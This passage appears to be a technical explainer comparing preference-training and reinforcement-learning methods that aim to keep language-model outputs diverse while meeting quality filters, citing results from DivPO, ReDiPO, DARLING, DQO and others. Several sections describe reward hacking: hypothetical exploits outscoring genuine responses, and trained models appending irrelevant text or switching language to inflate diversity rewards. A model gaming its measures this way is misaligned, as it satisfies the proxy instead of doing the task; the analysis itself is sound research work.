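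Such a program is still a maximiser, but it maximises the probability of passing instead of the score. It resembles Armstrong's agent that keeps counting its nine paperclips to become more certain of having them. The pass mark does no harm if only winning matters, but it is less suitable for studying a game, because many moves may win and the program has little basis for ranking them. In a handicap game, where the stronger side starts far behind, most moves may have nearly the same small chance of winning. For game analysis and handicap play, Wu added a term that rewards a larger margin but levels off as the margin grows. KataGo can then distinguish between winning moves but gains little from pursuing an enormous win.

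Predicting the score also helps the network learn. A win or loss is only one piece of information about a whole game, and it doesn't show which part of the board the network misjudged. KataGo's network therefore learns to predict the final margin and who will own each point. In a shorter experiment without these predictions, KataGo needed about 1.65 times as much training to reach the same strength. Training a program to predict a detailed measure, rather than rewarding it for a high value, can speed up learning without giving it an incentive to increase that measure.

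## Choosing the most diverse response that passes a quality filter

Language models that write stories or answer questions usually learn from human preferences, or from a reward model's estimate of them, rather than from an undisputed result, as chess and Go programs do. This training tends to make their output less varied. In *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026) asked Qwen3-4B, a small language model, ten times to invent a monster for a game set underground. It described nearly the same creature every time, a translucent child spirit with a name such as Hollow Echo or Glimmerwraith.

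They also used NoveltyBench, which collects ten answers to each prompt and counts how many are functionally different. The base version of Qwen3-4B, which had only learned to continue text, averaged 8.8 different answers, while the version trained to follow instructions averaged 2.6. The averages for two other models fell from 8.2 to 5.6 and from 8.8 to 5.2. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) lists several earlier studies with similar findings. The base version met the stated constraints on only 35% of test prompts, against 82% for the trained version, so going back to it is not a solution.

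### Why preference training narrows output

The loss of variety comes partly from the objective, which favours high rewards exponentially even with a KL penalty. If two responses start out equally likely and the penalty weight is 0.1, a response with a reward of 0.95 becomes twice as likely as one with 0.88, and 33 times as likely as one with 0.60. A larger weight preserves more variety but also more of the original model's faults. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Diverse Preference Optimization* that responses with the same reward should be about equally likely, and that a small gap in reward should make only a small difference in likelihood.

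*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) attributes some of the loss of diversity to the direction in which developers usually measure KL divergence. Measured that way, it penalises a model heavily for producing responses that the original model almost never wrote, but only lightly for dropping most of those it did write. The preferences themselves may also be narrow. Samuel and colleagues cite research suggesting that people who compare responses favour typical ones, so even a perfect model of their choices would reward typical responses.

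### Direct preference optimisation

Many developers now train models on preferences with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. It uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected, and doesn't require reinforcement learning.

The method starts from the solution of the penalised problem, π(*x*) = γ(*x*) × exp(*p*(*x*)/β)/*Z*, where γ is the original model, *p* the reward and β the penalty weight. Solving for the reward gives

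*p*(*x*) = β ln(π(*x*)/γ(*x*)) + β ln *Z*.

The term with *Z* is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. DPO also assumes that the probability of preferring one response to another is σ(difference in reward), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). For a chosen response *c* and a rejected response *r*, training then minimises

loss = −ln σ(β ln(π(*c*)/γ(*c*)) − β ln(π(*r*)/γ(*r*))).

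Before training, π equals γ and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. If β is 0.1, doubling the probability of the chosen response and halving that of the rejected one lowers the loss only to 0.63. With this β, the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one must rise by a factor of 9¹⁰, about 3.5 billion, for σ to reach 90%. That factor is less extreme for long responses, because their probabilities are products over hundreds of tokens. The loss never reaches zero, so training keeps raising the probability of the chosen response relative to that of the rejected one.

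The loss does not include the scores, so a pair scored 0.95 and 0.20 has the same effect as a pair scored 0.61 and 0.60. The choice of pairs therefore determines what the model learns. A developer with a reward model usually samples several responses and pairs the best with the worst, which trains the model towards the highest-scoring responses.

### How DivPO chooses its pairs

Lanchantin and colleagues kept this loss, with β at 0.1, and changed the choice of pairs. Their method, DivPO, has five steps.

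1. The model writes a pool of responses to a prompt.
2. A reward model scores each one.
3. The program forms a high group and a low group. A parameter ρ, between 0 and 50%, sets their size as a share of the range from the lowest score to the highest. Responses within that distance of the top are in the high group, and responses within that distance of the bottom are in the low group.
4. The program takes the most diverse response in the high group as the chosen one and the least diverse response in the low group as the rejected one.
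5. The model trains on this pair.

Suppose six responses score 0.95, 0.90, 0.88, 0.60, 0.30 and 0.20, and ρ is 25%. The scores span 0.75, and a quarter of that is about 0.19, so the high group starts at about 0.76 and the low group ends at about 0.39. If diversity means a low probability under the model, the result might look like this:

| Score | Probability under the model | Group | Role in DivPO | Role in best-against-worst DPO |
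|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 4% | High | – | Chosen |
| 0.90 | 2% | High | – | – |
| 0.88 | 0.5% | High | Chosen | – |
| 0.60 | 3% | Neither | – | – |
| 0.30 | 1% | Low | Rejected | – |
| 0.20 | 0.2% | Low | – | Rejected |

Within the high group, a higher reward doesn't make a response more likely to be chosen, so the reward works as a gate. When ρ is 0, DivPO is the same as DPO that pairs the best response with the worst. When ρ is 50%, the cutoff between the two groups is 0.575, so the response scoring 0.60 also passes, and DivPO would choose it if it were the rarest.

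### A mark that moves with the pool

The pass mark is relative to the pool, so at least one response always passes. If the six scores were 0.10, 0.09, 0.08, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, three responses would still pass, and the model would learn to imitate one of them. If all six were excellent, the program would still reject one.

As with a relative mark on an agent's return, one exploit with an extreme score can push all genuine responses below the pass mark. If a seventh response is added to the original pool and is worthless but scores 10, the high group contains only that exploit, and all six genuine responses fall into the low group. DivPO then trains the model to prefer the exploit to the most ordinary genuine response.

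DivPO offers more protection when exploits score only slightly above genuine work. In the running example, 1% of responses are exploits, and these outscore everything else. Best-against-worst DPO therefore chooses an exploit in 63% of pools of 100. If 20 responses pass the filter and exploits are no rarer than the others, DivPO chooses an exploit in 5% of pools. If exploits are always the rarest responses that pass, DivPO also chooses one in 63% of pools.

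When the pools come from the model as it trains, measuring diversity by the model's own probability helps DivPO stop choosing a trick that becomes common, because the trick also becomes more probable. This doesn't work for a trick with many wordings, because each wording stays rare. DivPO also can't directly make a successful trick less common, because a high-scoring response never enters the low group.

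### Measuring diversity in text

Lanchantin and colleagues tried three ways of ranking responses by diversity.

- *Model probability* treats a response as more diverse the less likely the model was to write it. This needs no other responses for comparison.
- *Word frequency* treats a response as more diverse if its words are rare among the responses in its group.
- A *language-model judge* reads the group and names the most and least unusual response.

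All three measures can go wrong. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so longer responses are usually less probable, and a ranking that favours improbable responses will favour longer ones unless it accounts for length. One remedy is to average the log probability over the tokens. Misspelt and invented words are also rare, so the first two measures favour them unless the quality filter removes them.

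The researchers graded the finished models with three further measures on sets of responses to the same prompt. They counted the distinct words, estimated the model's entropy, and calculated a *compression ratio* by joining the responses, compressing them with gzip and dividing the compressed size by the original size. Repetitive text compresses well, so it has a low ratio. Entropy is the average negative logarithm of the model's probability, the same quantity that the model-probability ranking uses to select responses. A rise in entropy after such selection is therefore weak evidence of useful variety.

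### Personas in a fixed format

The choice of quality evaluator also matters, and it varied between the four tasks. ArmoRM, in the table, is a reward model.

| Task | Quality filter in training | Main quality grader afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Personas | Correct format | ArmoRM |
| Five keywords for a story | ArmoRM | ArmoRM |
| Full story from keywords | ArmoRM, on the keywords | ArmoRM, on the stories |
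| General instructions | ArmoRM | GPT-4 |

In the persona task, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model had to give a character's first name, city of birth and occupation in JSON, a structured text format. The reward was 1 if the output was a valid description and nothing else, and 0 otherwise. Before training, the model named the character Astrid more than 10% of the time, and sampling more randomly sharply reduced quality.

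Every valid description has the same reward, so the researchers made the high-reward and low-reward groups identical. DivPO chose the most unusual valid description and rejected the least unusual one, even though both passed the quality filter. This can't happen in the ordinary version of the method. Additional pairs set valid descriptions against invalid ones, and the DPO models trained only on these additional pairs.

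The researchers sampled 10,000 descriptions from each model and divided the number of distinct names, cities or occupations by the number of valid descriptions. In the table, "online" means the model wrote new pools throughout training. The DivPO rows use word frequency. The last column is the diversity figure multiplied by the number of valid descriptions.

| Method | Valid descriptions | Average diversity | Distinct values per attribute |
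|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.5% | 24.1% | about 1,100 |
| DPO | 99.3% | 20.4% | about 2,000 |
| DivPO | 98.7% | 45.0% | about 4,400 |
| Online DPO | 99.99% | 8.5% | about 850 |
| Online DivPO | 99.8% | 54.1% | about 5,400 |

Lanchantin and colleagues report that online DivPO's largest gain in diversity over online DPO was 45.6%. That figure is a difference in percentage points. In relative terms, online DivPO was more than six times as diverse.

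The percentages make ordinary DPO look worse than it was. It produced nearly twice as many distinct values as the original model, but it also produced more than twice as many valid descriptions, which lowered the ratio. Online DPO did narrow the output, because it produced fewer distinct values from many more valid descriptions.

The filter and grader were separate here, since ArmoRM wasn't used in training. But its average scores ranged only from 0.134 to 0.142 across all the methods, so it hardly distinguished between them. The format test also has few weaknesses for a model to exploit, though it would accept a city that doesn't exist. The experiment shows that rewarding rarity among responses that pass an exact test can prevent collapse, but it doesn't test whether DivPO reduces exploitation of a flawed measure.

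### Keywords and stories

For the next task, the model had to list five words that could appear in a story with a given title. The researchers generated 6,000 titles, used 5,000 for training and sampled 100 responses for each of those 5,000. ArmoRM scored the responses, and the researchers trained the model on the resulting pairs. In testing, each model wrote 16 responses per title, so it could produce at most 80 distinct words per title.

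| Method | Distinct words | Average ArmoRM score | Wins against original model, by ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 47.8 | 0.118 | – |
| DPO | 31.1 | 0.176 | 84% |
| DivPO, ρ = 1% | 26.2 | 0.175 | 88% |
| DivPO, ρ = 10% | 34.3 | 0.172 | 84% |
| DivPO, ρ = 30% | 54.3 | 0.165 | 68% |
| DivPO, ρ = 50% | 72.1 | 0.145 | 40% |

These rows use model probability as the diversity measure. With the filter at 30%, DivPO's responses had 74.6% more distinct words than DPO's, and Lanchantin and colleagues put the loss of quality at 6.4%. But the win rate against the original model fell from 84% to 68%, which makes the loss look more serious. At 1%, the filter was so strict that DivPO produced fewer distinct words than DPO.

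At 50%, DivPO had a higher average score than the original model but lost most of the comparisons with it. The researchers gave a score of 0 to any response without exactly five words, because ArmoRM did not penalise such responses. This rule probably lowered the original model's average, which would explain the mismatch. The quality filter therefore had a known weakness that only a separate test revealed.

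ArmoRM both filtered the training responses and graded the results. If it overrated some kind of keyword, the filter would have let that keyword through and the grading would have counted it as good. The experiment therefore shows that DivPO gave more variety with a modest loss in ArmoRM's scores, but not that it reduced exploitation.

For the title "The Eyes of the World", DPO's 16 sampled lists contained 31 distinct words, and 11 of the lists included "witness". DivPO's lists contained 58 distinct words with the same average score. Its most common word, "omniscient", appeared in five lists. DivPO added some concrete images, such as an amulet and a mirage, but many of its words were grand adjectives like "ominous" and "enigmatic".

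The original Llama model then wrote a one-paragraph story from each list of keywords. DivPO had trained only the model that supplied the keywords. ArmoRM again scored the quality. With ρ at about 10%, the stories were more diverse than those written from the DPO model's keywords and similar in quality. Higher values of ρ increased diversity but slightly lowered quality.

The researchers printed four stories from each method with the title "The City of Lost Sounds". The 16 DivPO stories contained 802 distinct words, against 675 for DPO. Yet all four printed DPO stories and three of the four DivPO stories began with "In the City of Lost Sounds". Some of the new vocabulary in the DivPO stories came from phrases such as "luminesce interventions" and "Echter harmonies", which a reader might not consider an improvement.

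*Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* found this kind of repetition more generally. It reports that diversity in how stories open and how their emotions rise and fall still collapsed after training with methods intended to preserve it. Measures based on words or on the similarity of whole texts can miss this collapse.

### General instructions and a separate judge

In their last experiment, Lanchantin and colleagues trained models on 10,000 prompts that people had sent to ChatGPT. ArmoRM filtered the training responses, and GPT-4 compared the trained models' answers with those of a stronger model, GPT-4 Turbo. The judge was therefore independent of the filter, but both learned from human preferences and may share some weaknesses.

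After a correction for length, DPO won 41.3% of comparisons. DivPO won between 41.7% and 44.1% with ρ from 10% to 40%, but only 31.3% with ρ at 50%. The paper's abstract reports a 2.4% improvement in win rate and a 46.2% increase in diversity. Both figures are relative and come from the 40% setting, which raised the win rate from 41.3% to 42.3%, a difference of less than one standard error.

All four settings up to 40% did better than DPO, which is mildly encouraging. But all four comparisons used the same DPO model, so one unlucky DPO run would have produced the same pattern. The safer conclusion is that the added variety did not lower quality, as measured by a judge that had not selected the responses.

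With the lax 50% filter, answers were about twice as long as DPO's and contained nearly twice as many distinct words, so much of their apparent variety may have come from length. At 40%, answers were 12% longer but had 46% more distinct words, so length explains little of that gain.

Another test, also using ArmoRM to score quality, compared DivPO with DPO on pools of 16, 32 and 64 responses. DivPO beat DPO at every pool size when ρ was 10% or 20%. Higher values of ρ worked better with smaller pools. This may be because the most unusual response in a larger pool is more extreme, so a larger pool needs a stricter filter.

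### A test by another group

Samuel and colleagues trained three models with DivPO and tested them on NoveltyBench. The number of different answers changed by 0%, −6% and −4%, all within the margin of error. When they asked for an underground monster again, the DivPO version of Qwen3-4B produced a Glimmerwisp, a Glimmermaw and a Glimmerhollow.

This was a rival group's version of the method. It used different prompts and trained small added modules instead of the whole network. The result may also differ because NoveltyBench counts answers that are functionally different, whereas Lanchantin and colleagues mostly counted words. For example, giving the same monster a new name adds a word without adding a functionally different answer.

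Samuel and colleagues argue that the main obstacle is the pool. If earlier training has made a model stop suggesting stone spiders, no way of choosing among its responses will bring them back. Their method, ReDiPO, therefore takes 16 responses from the base model and 16 from the trained one. The trained model rewrites the base model's responses in its own style while keeping their content. One filter then removes unsafe responses, and another removes those that score below 85% of the trained model's average. (If that average were negative, 85% of it would be a higher number, so the filter would reject an average response.)

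ReDiPO then pairs responses with similar reward scores and prefers the more diverse one. It measures diversity by converting each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning:

diversity of a response = 1 − its similarity to the most similar other response.

A response with a near-copy in the pool scores close to 0, even if its wording is unusual. Matching by reward also separates diversity from quality. In DivPO, by contrast, the chosen response is usually both better and rarer than the rejected one, so the model may learn mostly from the difference in quality.

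ReDiPO raised the number of different answers in all three models, from 2.6 to 6.0, from 5.6 to 7.4 and from 5.2 to 7.4. A language model that had taken no part in the filtering scored the models' conversations from 1 to 10. Qwen3-4B's score fell from 7.5 to 7.0, while the other two models' scores rose slightly. One of those two became less accurate at following exact instructions, dropping from 74% to 68%. All three became less likely to comply with harmful requests. Each figure comes from a single training run.

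In experiments on OLMo-3-7B, one of the models, almost all of the gain in diversity disappeared when the researchers picked pairs at random. Without the reward filter, the model still gave 7.2 different answers, and its conversation score fell from about 7.0 to 6.7, a difference within the margin of error. Matching pairs by reward may have partly compensated for the missing filter.

### Weighting unusual responses

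A designer can also reward rarity without a pass mark. *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much each training response differs from the others written for the same prompt, and calls this its *deviation*. The paper's version of DPO multiplies each pair's loss by the deviation of its chosen response. A pair whose chosen response has a deviation of 0.8 therefore gets four times the weight of a pair whose chosen response has a deviation of 0.2.

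The preference data still determines which response in a pair is preferred, and rarity affects only how much the model learns from that pair. The model therefore never learns to prefer a worse response because it is unusual, but a common, high-quality response receives little weight. The method also has no pass mark above which extra quality stops counting.

According to The Decoder's *Midjourney develops new method to improve LLMs creative writing range*, the trained models wrote texts that were 23% more diverse, but quality fell by 5% on a measure based on Reddit votes. Human testers supported these findings. Given an opening line about a frightened new king, GPT-4o mostly wrote about nervous rulers, while a much smaller model trained by Chung and colleagues also produced a bear prince and an underwater ghost story.

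Samuel and colleagues compared this method with ReDiPO on Qwen3-4B, using 5,500 of its creative-writing prompts. Deviation weighting produced a larger number of different answers (6.8 against 5.9) but a much lower conversation score (5.3 against 7.4). After deviation weighting, the model complied with 30% of harmful requests, compared with 7.5% after ReDiPO and 4% before either method. Deviation weighting used stories written by people, whereas ReDiPO used responses that the trained model had written or rewritten. This difference in data could explain much of the difference in results. None of the quality tests focused on whether the stories were good.

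### Near-equal responses as ties

Ordinary DPO requires a preferred response in every pair, even when both responses are equally good. Tie-aware versions add a tie as a third possible outcome in the preference model. A tie is most likely when the two rewards are equal, so training on one moves the rewards closer together.

In DPO, the reward of a response depends on how far its probability has moved from the original model's. Two tied responses should therefore become more or less likely by the same factor. If the original model wrote one nine times as often as the other, a perfect tie preserves that ratio. Tie-aware training can stop preference training from adding a new bias towards one of the two, but it doesn't remove any bias the original model already had.

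### Several successful routes for an agent

In *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) developed a method that can change the ratio. They trained language-model agents on three tasks: following instructions in a small grid world, solving puzzles by changing the rules, and buying products from a simulated online shop. An agent that has learned only one route to success has no alternative if something blocks that route.

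Direct Diversity Optimization (DDO) first collects alternatives by returning to a point partway through a successful attempt and prompting a larger model for different actions. The larger model continues each attempt to the end, and the program records whether the attempt succeeded. This gives several successful and failed continuations from the same situation.

DDO then sets a target for how often the agent should use each successful continuation. If γ(*x*) is the starting model's probability of continuation *x*, the target is

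target(*x*) = γ(*x*)^α / (sum of γ^α over all successful continuations).

If two successful continuations have relative probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, an α of 1 keeps these shares and an α of 0 makes them equal. The researchers mainly used an α of 0.5, which gives shares of 0.75 and 0.25. In DPO terms, the common continuation should then win a comparison with the rare one less than half the time, because its share has to fall. With β set to 1, the target is 25%. When a successful continuation is compared with a failed one, the target is 100% and the loss is the same as in DPO.

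The results in the table are averages over the three tasks. Every method trained on the same continuations. Coverage is the number of different successful strategies divided by the number of attempts.

| Method | Success rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| DPO | 0.68 | 0.31 |
| DivPO, by frequency | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| DivPO, by probability | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| Tie-aware DPO, Rao–Kupper version | 0.65 | 0.31 |
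| Tie-aware DPO, Davidson version | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| DDO | 0.76 | 0.40 |

Only DDO improved on the starting model's coverage. DivPO was barely better than DPO, though Ko and colleagues had to adapt it to choose between actions instead of written responses. When they changed one action in successful grid-world attempts, DDO recovered 75.2% of the time, compared with 69.7% for DPO.

More variety in the target did not always help. In the grid world, a target that gave every successful continuation equal weight produced a success rate of 0.87 and a coverage of 0.48. Setting α to 0.5, which kept part of the starting model's preference, raised the success rate to 0.92 and coverage to 0.52.

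Making DPO's choices more random is a simpler way to get variety, and it worked almost as well as DDO on coverage. When Ko and colleagues raised the sampling temperature from 0.6 to 1.5, DPO's coverage rose from 0.31 to 0.39, compared with 0.40 for DDO. Its average success rate fell only from 0.68 to 0.67, although they describe the gain as coming at the expense of success. DDO's clearer advantage is that its agents succeed more often.

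These tasks have reliable tests of success because the simulation records whether the agent completed the instruction. The online shop gives a graded score, and Ko and colleagues counted 0.9 or more as success. If a test accepted a worthless trick, DDO would treat the trick like any other successful continuation, and an α below 1 would increase its share if the starting model rarely used it. Lanchantin and colleagues also note that DivPO, because it trains on pairs, doesn't work with reinforcement-learning methods such as GRPO, which have to include the quality requirement in the reward or the training objective.

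## Quality requirements inside language-model reinforcement learning

GRPO, short for *group relative policy optimisation*, is a common reinforcement-learning method for language models. For each prompt the model writes a group of responses, and training makes each one more or less likely according to its *advantage*,

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

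When a reward model supplies the rewards, every extra point raises a response's advantage. A pass/fail test gives all passing responses the same advantage, but the advantage formula does not favour rare passing responses over common ones.

### Maximum entropy at a required average reward

Pan and colleagues developed QEMPO (quality-constrained entropy maximisation policy optimisation), which maximises the entropy of the model's output provided that the average reward is at least *R*. They set *R* to the average reward that ordinary penalised training would reach. The best solution is

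π(*x*) = exp(λ*p*(*x*)) / *Z*.

This is the solution of the penalised problem without the original model's probability γ(*x*). Two responses with the same reward are therefore equally likely, no matter how rarely the original model wrote one of them. The requirement applies to the average reward, so a response's probability still rises exponentially with its reward.

A variant, QEMPO-KL, also limits the KL divergence from the original model. Its solution is

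π(*x*) = γ(*x*)^*a* × exp(*b* × *p*(*x*)) / *Z*,

where *a* lies between 0 and 1. Suppose two responses have the same reward and the original model wrote one nine times as often as the other. Penalised training keeps the ratio at 9 to 1, and QEMPO makes it 1 to 1. QEMPO-KL falls in between, at about 4.8 to 1 with the weights from the main experiments.

Pan and colleagues set the divergence limit to the divergence of the penalised solution. If the two limits are enforced strictly, only the penalised solution satisfies both, because any other distribution that did would score at least as high on average reward minus weighted divergence, and that objective has only one best solution. QEMPO-KL can therefore raise entropy only by violating one of its limits.

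Neither limit applied in the experiments, because Pan and colleagues fixed the weights in advance instead of adjusting them until the averages met the requirements. The weight on the score was 250 for QEMPO and 100 for the penalised method. In the ideal solutions, a response that scores 0.01 higher is therefore 12 times as likely under QEMPO and 2.7 times as likely under the penalised method. Because QEMPO favours high scores more strongly, its extra variety must come from no longer favouring the original model's usual responses.

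The offline experiments trained four models on existing preference pairs, using a DPO loss altered to match the new formulas. The table gives average diversity (of vocabulary, meaning and sentence structure) and then quality on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations. GPT-4o, which was not used in the training, scored the quality.

| Model | Original | Penalised training | QEMPO | QEMPO-KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
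| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 41.3 / 6.00 | 40.4 / 6.30 | 42.9 / 6.54 | 42.5 / 6.43 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 41.3 / 5.32 | 41.8 / 5.68 | 43.8 / 5.82 | 44.1 / 5.55 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 37.3 / 7.78 | 37.0 / 7.90 | 38.7 / 7.92 | 38.3 / 7.96 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 39.5 / 7.67 | 38.0 / 7.80 | 39.2 / 7.84 | 39.7 / 7.31 |

QEMPO gave more variety than penalised training on all four models. Its quality gains on the two larger models, 0.02 and 0.04, are within the variation between runs. On the largest model, QEMPO-KL scored lower than the original model. If GPT-4o and the reward agreed, a working quality requirement should have prevented this. On the smallest Qwen model, quality scores ranged from 6.30 to 6.54 across five values of QEMPO's weight, and the table shows the result for the value that scored highest.

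In the online experiment, Pan and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 12,000 mathematics problems, with ten responses to each. The new objective penalises the variance of the responses' log probabilities, which is zero when all ten are equally likely. Entropy rose on wrong answers in this experiment until the researchers restricted the penalty to correct ones. In their simplified published code, the penalty applies only when every response to a problem is correct, which replaces the requirement on the average with one that the whole group must meet.

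Pan and colleagues measured the result with *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the others has a pass@1 and a pass@10 of 50%. A model that solves each problem half the time also has a pass@1 of 50%, but its pass@10 is 99.9%. QEMPO and QEMPO-KL matched penalised training at *k* = 1 and outperformed it as *k* grew, most clearly on harder problems. The paper shows this in a graph without giving the figures. An answer checker decides what is correct, so the result doesn't depend on a judge's preferences.

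### Products, sums and gates

DARLING, a method from Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, multiplies the two aims:

reward = quality score × diversity.

A response's diversity is the share of the other responses in its group that a trained classifier labels as different in meaning, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

The table compares this product with a sum and with a gate at 0.6 that pays only for diversity. The four responses are invented.

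| Response | Proxy score | Diversity | Sum | Product | Gate, then diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good and ordinary | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.24 | 0.3 |
| Good and unusual | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.63 | 0.9 |
| Gibberish | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Exploit | 4.0 | 0.3 | 4.3 | 1.20 | 0.3 |

The sum gives gibberish the same score as an ordinary good response. The product ranks gibberish last but the exploit first, because at a diversity of 0.3 each extra point of proxy score still adds 0.3 to the total. Under the gate, the exploit scores no higher than an ordinary good response, but this would no longer hold if the exploit were also the most unusual response.

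Multiplying a response's quality score by its diversity also makes the ranking depend on where the score's zero lies. Training a reward model on comparisons doesn't determine that zero. Suppose one response scores 1 with a diversity of 1, and another scores 2 with a diversity of 0.6. The products are 1 and 1.2, so the second response ranks higher. Adding 10 to both scores makes the products 11 and 7.2, so the first ranks higher. If scores are negative, more diversity lowers the reward.

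Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, use a weighted sum. (This is not the Chen who developed DGPO.) Their method, DQO, converts each response into a list of numbers, as ReDiPO does, treats the lists as vectors of length 1, and measures the volume that the vectors span. Two responses with similarity *s* have a squared volume of 1 − *s*², which is 1 for unrelated responses and 0 for copies. The objective for a group is

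sum of rewards + α × ln(squared volume) − KL penalty.

Here too, a higher score can offset similarity between responses. At a similarity of 0.8, the squared volume is 0.36, and its logarithm is about −1.02. One response therefore needs only about 1.02 × α of extra reward to offset the loss from being so similar to another.

Rewarding the volume can produce more varied responses than rewarding the average distance between them. When a model had to recommend one city to visit, ordinary GRPO produced Tokyo 97 times in 100. Rewarding the average distance produced four cities, but New Orleans and Asheville made up 85% of the answers, because two distant clusters are enough to give a high average. Rewarding the volume produced eleven cities, although three of them made up 86 of the 100 answers.

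The logarithm of a volume near zero is a large negative number, so Chen and colleagues add 1 to each diagonal entry of the similarity matrix before calculating the volume. The size of this added number partly determines how much quality is traded for diversity. When they added 0.1 instead of 1 on a set of general instructions, the average quality score fell from 6.56 to 3.44 while diversity rose sharply.

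### Open-ended answers and separate judges

Li and colleagues trained Llama models on 10,000 prompts from real conversations, using a reward model to score quality. They then used GPT-4o to compare answers on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to rate creative writing. Neither judge was used in training. The last column is NoveltyBench's count of different answers out of ten. All figures are for the 8-billion-parameter model.

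| Method | AlpacaEval win rate | Creative-writing rating | Different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.9% | 636 | 5.3 |
| GRPO | 48.7% | 659 | 2.1 |
| DivPO | 43.5% | 639 | 4.3 |
| DARLING | 55.2% | 905 | 5.5 |

At 70 billion parameters, DARLING received a creative-writing rating of 1,531, against 1,261 for GRPO. Judges not used in its training thus rated its writing higher in quality, even though DARLING also rewards something besides quality. Li and colleagues attribute this to wider exploration during training.

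Part of DARLING's improvement comes from another change, which is that it no longer divides the advantage by the standard deviation. That division magnifies trivial differences. Eight responses that score between 0.70 and 0.72 affect the model as much as eight that score between 0.2 and 0.9, even if the small gaps are mostly noise in the reward model. When Li and colleagues removed the division from ordinary GRPO, its AlpacaEval win rate rose to 52.6%, which closed more than half of the gap with DARLING. On a separate set of creative-writing prompts, also judged by GPT-4o, its win rate rose from 61.1% to 68.1%, compared with 68.8% for DARLING. They don't report Claude's rating for this version, so it is unclear how much of DARLING's large gain in that rating comes from rewarding diversity. The greater variety of DARLING's answers clearly does come from rewarding diversity, because GRPO without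 the division still gave only 2.3 different answers.

The count of different answers is less independent than the quality ratings are. NoveltyBench uses a classifier to count different answers, and Li and colleagues trained their own classifier on the same human judgements. Each classifier agreed with people on a little under 80% of the pairs that neither had seen, and the two may well make similar mistakes.

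Adding the quality and diversity scores worked almost as well as multiplying them once the researchers had put both on a common scale. With the sum, the model won 53.2% on AlpacaEval, gave 5.2 different answers, and did slightly better on the creative-writing prompts than it did with the product. The experiment supports rewarding both quality and diversity, but the researchers didn't test a gate, so it offers no evidence on whether extra proxy score should stop counting at some point.

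DQO's results on open-ended tasks are weaker evidence. The reward model used in training also scored the results, so the scores can't show whether the language model exploited it. On general instructions, DQO averaged 5.92, against 5.65 for training on reward alone. Elsewhere the paper gives 6.56 for what appears to be the same DQO setting, a discrepancy larger than the improvement. A language model and a small group of people judged DQO's answers more diverse, but they did not compare quality.

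### Correct answers with something added

In mathematics, the checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. DARLING multiplies this score by the response's diversity, so a correct answer is rewarded for its diversity and a wrong one gets 0. Li and colleagues trained a new classifier to recognise different solution strategies and tested two Qwen3 base models on four sets of competition problems that were not in the training data.

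| Method, 4-billion-parameter model | pass@1 | pass@128 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 14.3% | 50.2% |
| GRPO | 23.4% | 53.4% |
| Correctness × unusual word sequences | 22.5% | 54.5% |
| DARLING | 26.9% | 61.0% |

The model with 14 billion parameters gained 1.9 percentage points over GRPO at pass@1 and 10.2 points at pass@128.

The third row replaces the strategy classifier with the share of a response's four-word sequences that appear in no other response in the group. The model learned to raise this share by writing in a different language or adding reflections on how hard the problem was. Neither change makes an answer wrong, so the gate doesn't stop it. This illustrates the displacement argument, because the quality test was sound and training exploited the diversity measure instead.

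Chen and colleagues saw the same thing with a different diversity measure. When they rewarded only the correctness of the final answer, the model first gave a correct answer, which earned the reward, and then wrote random or irrelevant text, which increased its diversity. They replaced the pass/fail reward with a reward model that scored the whole response, including the irrelevant part. They list the need for a reward model as a limitation, since many reasoning tasks rely on correctness alone. With the reward model, DQO solved 76.3% of school mathematics problems at the first attempt and 91.2% within ten attempts, compared with 76.8% and 87.9% for GRPO.

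The trick worked because the test checked only the final answer, so it doesn't show that graded scores are safer than gates. A second gate that rejects text after the answer would also have blocked the trick, though it wouldn't catch padding inside the solution. The DARLING result suggests improving the diversity measure as well, because a classifier that recognises strategies gives no credit for a change of language.

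### Agents that can fail in unusual ways

Agents that act in a simulation have a natural gate, since the simulation records whether they completed the task. Fu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents*, don't use it that way during training. Their method, TJPO, adds a diversity term to the advantage of every attempt, whether or not the attempt succeeded:

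new advantage = usual advantage + λ × standardised diversity.

The designer chooses what should vary, such as the places an agent visits or the kinds of action it takes, and an attempt's diversity is its average distance from the others in its group. (A second version uses a volume, as DQO does.)

Rewarding diversity in failed attempts does little harm when most attempts succeed. If seven of eight succeed, the failure has a usual advantage of about −2.65, which a diversity term with λ = 0.3 can't outweigh. If only one of eight succeeds, each failure has a usual advantage of about −0.38. A failure whose diversity is 1.5 standard deviations above the group's average then gains 0.45, which makes its advantage slightly positive, so training makes it more likely. If all eight fail, diversity is the only thing left to reward at the level of whole attempts. Training may then favour new ways of failing,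 as happened with the swarm robots that found new ways to die. Measuring diversity only among the successful attempts would remove this risk.

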